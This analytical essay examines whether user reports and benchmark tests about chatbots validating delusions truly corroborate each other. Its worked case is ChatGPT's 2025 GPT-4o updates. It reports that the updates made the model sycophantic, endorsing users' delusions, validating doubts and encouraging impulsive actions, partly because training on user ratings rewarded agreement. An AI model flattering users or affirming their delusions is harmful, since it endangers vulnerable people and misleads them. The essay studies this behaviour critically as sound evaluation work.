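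Notoriety bias raises the number of reports about a publicised harm, and the same publicity can influence what researchers test. Moore and colleagues open their paper with news stories about delusions, lawsuits against OpenAI and five congressional hearings in 2025. These are sensible reasons to study the subject, but the existence of a test is not separate evidence that the harm is common, because the same stories may also have prompted people to report it.

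Suppose journalists cover four of 20 possible harms. People mainly report those four, and laboratories test only those four and find a problem each time. If an analyst records "no problem found" for the other 16, reports and tests will appear to agree on all 20, but the agreement on the 16 is not evidence because nobody tested them. Recording them as untested avoids this error, and testing a random few would show whether problems are concentrated in the publicised harms.

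News coverage of a chatbot affects the decision to test it more than it affects the result. The result can still be informative if the investigators set their test messages and scoring rule in advance, then tested several products in the same way. It is less informative if they kept rewriting the messages until one chatbot produced the reply they had read about. An analyst can look for a dated plan and ask how many versions of the test the investigators tried.

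Publicity can also make a model look safer on a test than it is. A company may train its next model to handle the conversations that made headlines, and a test based on those conversations would then miss failures in less famous ones. Publishing the test carries a similar risk, because public test questions can end up in the data used to train models, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality*. Testing the model with new messages about unpublicised delusions would show whether it has improved more generally.

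### Popular products are reported and tested more

Most of the Human Line Project's accounts involve ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models are also prominent in tests. Of the 18 models or settings compared in DelusionEval, seven were from OpenAI and none were from a companion app. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that Character.AI, the largest service offering chatbot characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. DelusionEval provides no evidence about whether such a service is safer than ChatGPT.

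Popularity alone can make report counts and test results agree. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally harmful, but A has ten times as many users. A receives 100 reports and B receives ten. Because A is more popular, researchers run 20 tests on it and only two on B. Half the tests of each chatbot find a problem, which gives ten findings for A and one for B. A therefore ranks as more harmful by both counts.

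For tests, the analyst can solve this by giving every product the same test and comparing the share that each product fails, which is 50% for both. For reports, the analyst needs the number of reports per relevant conversation or a reporting odds ratio. A ranking based on raw counts should not get extra weight just because a second raw count agrees with it.

### Shared judges and labels

Reports and tests can agree because the same person or program labeled both and made the same errors. Suppose an automated judge sometimes mistakes a warm tone for endorsement of a delusion. Chatbots A and B each endorse delusions in 10% of replies, and the judge catches 80% of those. It also wrongly flags 20% of A's acceptable replies, because A is warm, but only 5% of B's. The measured rates would be 26% for A and 12.5% for B. If the analyst used this judge for both the transcripts attached to reports and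 the replies in a test, both would show A endorsing delusions about twice as often as B, even though the true rates are equal.

GPT-5.1 helped select the histories for DelusionEval by rating how clearly each candidate showed the behaviour. People then reviewed the candidates, and GPT-5.1 later scored the replies. If GPT-5.1 tended to misread a certain style as delusional, histories in that style were more likely to be selected. The same error could then raise the score for the original transcripts, so some of the fall from 86.2% to 50.3% might reflect GPT-5.1's scoring errors rather than a change in the replies.

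A second automated judge is a useful but incomplete check. In earlier work on the 16 behaviours, a Google model agreed with human coders about as well as GPT-5.1 did (kappa 0.56 and 0.51). Two models with similar kappas can make the same mistakes or different ones, so the analyst also needs to compare their errors.

People can share a bias too. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so he held repeated training sessions and group discussions. Such training is good practice within a study, but if the same trainers taught both the people who coded the reports and the people who scored the test, the trainers' view of harm would influence both results.

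It is better to have separate groups of clinicians code the reports and the test replies, without telling them which chatbot wrote what. Each group should also code a small sample of the other's material. If the groups code many of the same replies differently, they may be using different definitions, which could hide real agreement between the reports and the tests or create false agreement.

### Selective publication

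Published tests may be unrepresentative of the tests that people run. Li and colleagues found that the industry developers they interviewed relied on internal evaluations, which used deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback. They cite earlier evidence that companies rarely share such tools. One developer thought that companies often published safety benchmarks for public relations. Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but companies have a reason to publish good results more readily than bad ones.

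Outside researchers may have the opposite incentive, because a chatbot that encourages delusions makes a more interesting paper than one that does not. Suppose ten laboratories independently run the test from the first example, and only those that find a failure publish. At least one failure is almost certain to appear if X is unusual, but the chance is still 89% if it is not. Learning of a published failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12, and raises the probability that X is unusual from 33% to 36% instead of 60%. If the analyst then learned that X had passed the other nine tests, the probability would fall below 1%.

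Missing company data can have a similar effect. According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who discuss suicide by May 2026, although Gemini was the second-largest service. OpenAI had published such a figure for ChatGPT. Someone searching for company evidence would therefore find a problem only at OpenAI, because it had disclosed its data.

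An analyst can ask laboratories and companies for unpublished results and look for tests that they announced but never reported. A registered plan is especially helpful because it records the test before anyone knows the result. When a company bases a test on user feedback, the analyst also needs to check whether the same users sent their complaints to a regulator or support group.

### An audit of where the evidence came from

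These checks can be combined into a short audit before anyone treats agreement as corroboration:

1. **Trace each report to a person.** Record who found them, what prompted the report and whether the same case appears elsewhere. Put tests and general warnings in a separate list.
2. **Trace the test to its materials.** Find out where the messages, the list of behaviours and the choice of products came from. Acknowledgements and appendices often contain this information.
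3. **List everything that influenced both.** This includes support groups, transcripts, news stories, judges, definitions and funders.
4. **State which way each link would push the results.** A link matters most if it would make both lines of evidence err in the same direction.
5. **Remove the link and repeat the comparison.** If this is impossible, run a new test from separate materials.
6. **Search for missing results.** Count the tests that people planned or ran, as well as those they published.

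Here is part of the audit for the Human Line Project's reports and DelusionEval:

| Origin | Reports coded by Morrin and colleagues | DelusionEval | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human Line Project's online form | Introductions from the Human Line Project and others | Same group; overlap between individuals unknown |
| Product | ChatGPT in 68% of accounts | GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies | Largely shared |
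| Labels | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 | Separate |
| Funding | OpenAI funded unrelated work by two researchers | OpenAI grant | Shared funder |

The first two links are a serious problem for the claim that chatbots in general validate delusions, because both studies mostly concern one company's product and people in contact with one support group. The separate labels are reassuring, since an error by GPT-5.1 could not have affected the clinicians' codes. The shared funder is a poor explanation for the agreement, because pressure from OpenAI would probably have favoured its products, and both studies reported bad behaviour by them.

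The support group or the researchers may be able to check privately how many people took part in both studies. If nobody can answer a question like this, the analyst should calculate the result under both extremes. In the invented example, the analyst would give a probability between 33% and 60% and say what information would narrow that range.

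## A worked case: ChatGPT and delusional beliefs in 2025

OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times in spring 2025, and by summer newspapers were describing users who had become deluded while talking to it. Many people concluded that the changes had increased delusional episodes among users. To test that claim, an analyst first needs to know what changed and when.

### The timeline

Most of the product dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a post the company updated as the memory feature grew. The March emails come from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of GPT-5's launch and of an earlier New York Times story.

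| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT has about 300 million weekly users |
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive a wave of emails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has |
| 27 March | OpenAI updates GPT-4o to feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" |
| 10 April | ChatGPT starts drawing on all past conversations, for paying users |
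| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases another GPT-4o update, which proves very sycophantic |
| 27–29 April | OpenAI changes the model's instructions, then restores the March version |
| Late April | ChatGPT has about 500 million weekly users |
| 3 June | Free users start to get a lighter version of the wider memory |
| 13 June | The New York Times publishes a story about users who became deluded |
| 7 August | GPT-5 starts to replace GPT-4o as the default; the Human Line Project's data begin |
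| 3 October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania |
| 2 February 2026 | The Human Line Project's data end |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The 25 April update is the most famous of these changes, but users had it for only about four days. It could have started some episodes, though it is a poor explanation for those that began in July.

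The March update may matter more. OpenAI said the version it restored was more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates, including the restored one, as too sycophantic. If he was right, the default model was too agreeable from 27 March until 7 August, or about 19 weeks. An analyst should therefore count exposure from 27 March and set that date before looking at when people became ill.

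ChatGPT's expanded memory is another possible cause, because it can bring a delusion from one conversation into the next. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* quotes a user who says her delusions, and those of many others, began around the time of the April memory change. Her account is a useful lead, but recalled dates are weak evidence. OpenAI said in May that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

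### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about why the company released the April update. It had tested the model in four main ways:

- **Automated tests** of ability and behaviour gave generally good results.
- **A trial with a small number of users** found that they liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to return each day.
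- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the good results. The model probably became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had started to train it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement. A trial that measures whether users like the replies would favour sycophancy for the same reason.

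The passes were therefore no evidence that the update was safe for people prone to delusions. Users noticed the flattery within two days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time, so it also had no running count of possible delusions.

### What the onset dates can show

The Human Line Project's accounts are the main public source on when people became ill. Morrin and colleagues had a month and year of onset for 86 of the 185 accounts, and report that these dates were largely concentrated in the second and third quarters of 2025. They note that this timing matches the sycophantic update and wider memory, but may only reflect growing use.

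Relatives and friends supplied 53 of the 86 dates, so many are an observer's estimate of when the trouble began. The dates also cover every chatbot and every kind of psychological harm. Coders found delusions in 55% of all the accounts, and 68% of all the accounts involved ChatGPT. If the dated accounts had the same shares, and delusions were equally common in accounts of ChatGPT and of other chatbots, only about 32 of the 86 would describe delusions in ChatGPT users.

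A larger problem is that the form collected accounts from August 2025 to the start of February 2026. By then, most people who became ill in 2023 had recovered, given up or reported elsewhere, while people who became ill in January 2026 had hardly any time to respond. Reported onset dates would therefore cluster around the middle of 2025 even if ChatGPT had never changed.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose half of the people who report do so within four months of becoming ill, half of the rest within the next four months, and so on. Suppose also that only reports made from August to January count. In the middle column below, the same number of people become ill every month, while in the right-hand column the number grows in line with ChatGPT's weekly users.

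| Onset | Constant number of cases | Cases grow with users |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 18% | 7% |
| January to March 2025 | 13% | 9% |
| **April to June 2025** | **21%** | **20%** |
| **July to September 2025** | **29%** | **36%** |
| October to December 2025 | 17% | 26% |
| January 2026 | 1% | 2% |

The changes to ChatGPT have no effect in either column, yet the second and third quarters contain 50% of the onsets in one and 56% in the other. For 86 accounts, 56% is about 48. If the true count in those quarters were above about 57, chance would be unlikely to explain the excess over the 48 expected under this model.

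The result depends on the assumed delay. With a constant number of cases, a median delay of two months would put 59% of the onsets in those quarters, and a median of eight months would put 35% there. The Human Line Project could replace the assumption with real delays, since it presumably knows when each person filled in the form.

The model also produces a false recovery. Onsets in the right-hand column fall by 29% from the third quarter to the fourth, although the number of people becoming ill is still rising. An analyst who saw such a fall in the real data might credit GPT-5, which came out on the day the data begin.

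### Four explanations and their predictions

Changed behaviour, more use, publicity and existing illness could each explain the rise in reports, and all four may have contributed. These explanations lead to different predictions, most of which nobody has checked.

| Where to look | Changed behaviour | More use | Publicity | Illness came first | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset dates | Cases per user jump soon after 27 March | Cases rise gradually with use | Reports jump after coverage and include many old cases | Symptoms begin before heavy use | Partly |
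| Other chatbots | No jump in the same weeks | Cases rise wherever use grows | Reports rise if the coverage is about chatbots in general | Similar rates among similar users | No |
| Versions | Most cases per user with the March and April versions | Same rate for the same amount of use | More reports about whichever version is in the news | Little difference | Replies only |
| After August 2025 | New cases per user fall | New cases keep rising | Reports rise and fall with coverage | New cases continue at the same rate | No |

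Some of the rise in cases could come from more people using ChatGPT. Weekly users rose from about 300 million in January to 500 million in late April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and to 800 million by October. Growth before May was roughly 15% a month, which over two months would raise the number of cases by about a third. If onsets doubled between March and May, growth in users would explain only part of the increase.

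However, relevant use may have grown faster than the number of users. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it started becoming more common soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The trend in posts about AI sentience, which is closer to the delusions in the Human Line accounts, changed around the end of July 2024. These dates are approximate because the method could place a change only at one of twelve product releases, and people post only about what seems worth posting. Still, the posts suggest that people were already using ChatGPT in riskier ways long before spring 2025.

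ChatGPT's behaviour and the news coverage of it changed in the same week. On 30 April, VentureBeat (2025) described users' reports that ChatGPT was supporting "outright delusions", and Fortune (2025) covered the story the next day. The Human Line form opened more than three months later, so its accounts cannot be split into those from before and after the publicity.

News stories brought people to the group. The Pulitzer Center reported that a man who had become psychotic while talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned of the group from an article. But publicity cannot explain the emails OpenAI received in March, before any of this coverage. Those emails are the best public evidence that something unusual was happening by then, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how many there were or whether they arrived before the update of 27 March.

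**Existing illness.** The median length of chatbot use in the Human Line accounts was 12 months, and the median length of symptoms was four. These figures do not establish that most people used chatbots for months before they became ill, because they come from 64 and 84 accounts respectively, which may describe different people. They also do not show when use became heavy, which is what the prediction concerns, so only dated logs combined with a medical history could check it.

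The prediction that cases would fall after August is hard to test. OpenAI gave some paying users access to GPT-4o again soon after GPT-5's launch, and GPT-5 itself became safer over time. In OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the version released in October. If changes in the model's behaviour reduced cases, the fall might have come in October rather than August.

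GPT-4o's withdrawal in February 2026 is not much help either. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026), so even a very harmful model would have added few cases to the total. The Human Line data also end 11 days before the withdrawal.

### Did ChatGPT's behaviour change?

ChatGPT's behaviour certainly got worse in the last week of April. OpenAI admitted that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. ChatGPT's behaviour probably also got worse over the longer period from 27 March to 7 August. The main evidence for this is Altman's remark about earlier updates.

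A model that flatters users may not endorse their delusions. It might praise a bad business plan and still tell a frightened user that no one is reading their thoughts. Nobody has published a test that sent the same delusional messages to the versions of ChatGPT from before and after 27 March. DelusionEval found that GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, but it compared different models rather than successive updates to one model.

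### Did users suffer delusional episodes?

Some people did have delusional beliefs while using ChatGPT, beyond reasonable doubt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went into hospital and three died. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, read the logs of 19 people who reported harm and found signs of delusional thinking in all of them. Journalists had investigated some of these cases and corroborated events described in the logs. Psychiatric records include more cases, which came to light without anyone contacting a reporter or a support group.

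At an assumed rate of one in 5,000 a year, 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users would have become ill anyway. Fifty crises, or even 5,000, would therefore not show that more users than usual had become ill.

In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated the figure and that it cannot be used to determine whether these people's illness was related to AI. The estimate also covers only a single period after the changes, so without a figure for February 2025, we can't tell whether 0.07% was an increase.

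### Did the changes cause more episodes?

This is plausible but unproven. Experiments have found that agreeable chatbots can leave people more certain that they are right, and the March emails suggest that conversations had become strange before the press noticed. So some increase is more likely than none, but it could be anywhere from a handful of cases to many thousands.

The main objection is that nobody has compared the rate of new episodes before and after the changes. The onset dates are roughly what one would expect if the changes had no effect, given when the form was open and how fast use was growing. The other evidence is also less varied than it appears, because the Human Line Project collected the accounts, supplied some of the chat logs and introduced participants to DelusionEval's researchers.

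Moore and colleagues had too little data in their logs to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the conversations and GPT-5 for 11.8%, but GPT-4o had had far longer to do harm by the time they recruited participants, from September 2025 to January 2026. They found that GPT-5's conversations still contained sycophancy and delusions.

### Why ChatGPT's share of reports does not make it the most dangerous

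ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 Human Line accounts. Claude, Gemini, Grok, Copilot, Replika and Character.AI together have 38 mentions. Michigan Public (2026) also reports that many of the stories shared in the group involve ChatGPT, and that members describe unsettling encounters with Gemini and Claude.

ChatGPT also received 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. If every account that did not mention it concerned a rival, ChatGPT had between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many reports per visit as its rivals. If only the 38 named mentions count, the range is 1.1 to 2.2. The same accounts can therefore make ChatGPT look safer than its rivals or about twice as dangerous, depending on how the analyst treats missing names and measures traffic. Web visits also exclude app users and are a poor measure of long personal conversations.

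ChatGPT's share of the reports also depends on who submits them. It appears in 57.9% of first-hand accounts and 78.9% of second-hand ones, while Character.AI appears in 13.7% and 2.2%, respectively. Relatives may be more familiar with ChatGPT's name, or users of companion apps may be more likely to report their own experiences.

In tests, the problem is not unique to ChatGPT either. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation and had people rate the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk and generally got worse as the conversation went on. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were low-risk and intervened more strongly as the delusion developed. OpenAI therefore made one of the safest models tested and one of the riskiest. The study can't be used to rank the products people were using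 in spring 2025, since most of the models came out later.

### Data that would change the verdict

OpenAI could do more than anyone else to settle the causal claim. If it still has the conversations, it could apply one classifier to random samples from every week between January 2025 and February 2026 and count the users who showed signs of a delusion for the first time. Dividing that count by the number of long personal conversations with each version of ChatGPT would adjust for growth in use. Clinicians should check a sample of the conversations without knowing their dates, because the classifier might be better at recognising the delusions of one period than another.

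The trial that OpenAI ran before the April update could be even more informative, because some users got the new version while others did not. If 0.07% of users normally showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, about 34,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Publicity could not explain a difference between the groups, since there had been none about the new version, and neither could existing illness if OpenAI assigned users at random. The trial would still measure signs in messages rather than diagnoses, and only over a short period.

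The memory feature allows another comparison because the April release left out the UK and the European Economic Area, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*. During that time, paying users in London and New York had similar models, but only those in New York had the upgraded memory. If new episodes rose faster in New York, memory would be a likely reason. The Human Line data are too sparse for this comparison. They include only 26 accounts from Europe, and about 12 of those would have an onset date if dates were recorded at the average rate.

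Some useful work does not need OpenAI's help. The Human Line Project and Morrin and colleagues could publish counts of delusions alone, by month of onset, with separate figures for ChatGPT and other chatbots and the delay before each report. Lawsuits may also make dated transcripts public. OpenAI says a court has combined mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

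Researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean. If the rate of first signs of delusion per million long conversations at least doubled in the month after 27 March, stayed high until GPT-5 or its October update, and then fell by half, the causal claim would become probable. If the rate stayed flat throughout, growing use and publicity would better explain the reports, however badly GPT-4o behaved in tests.
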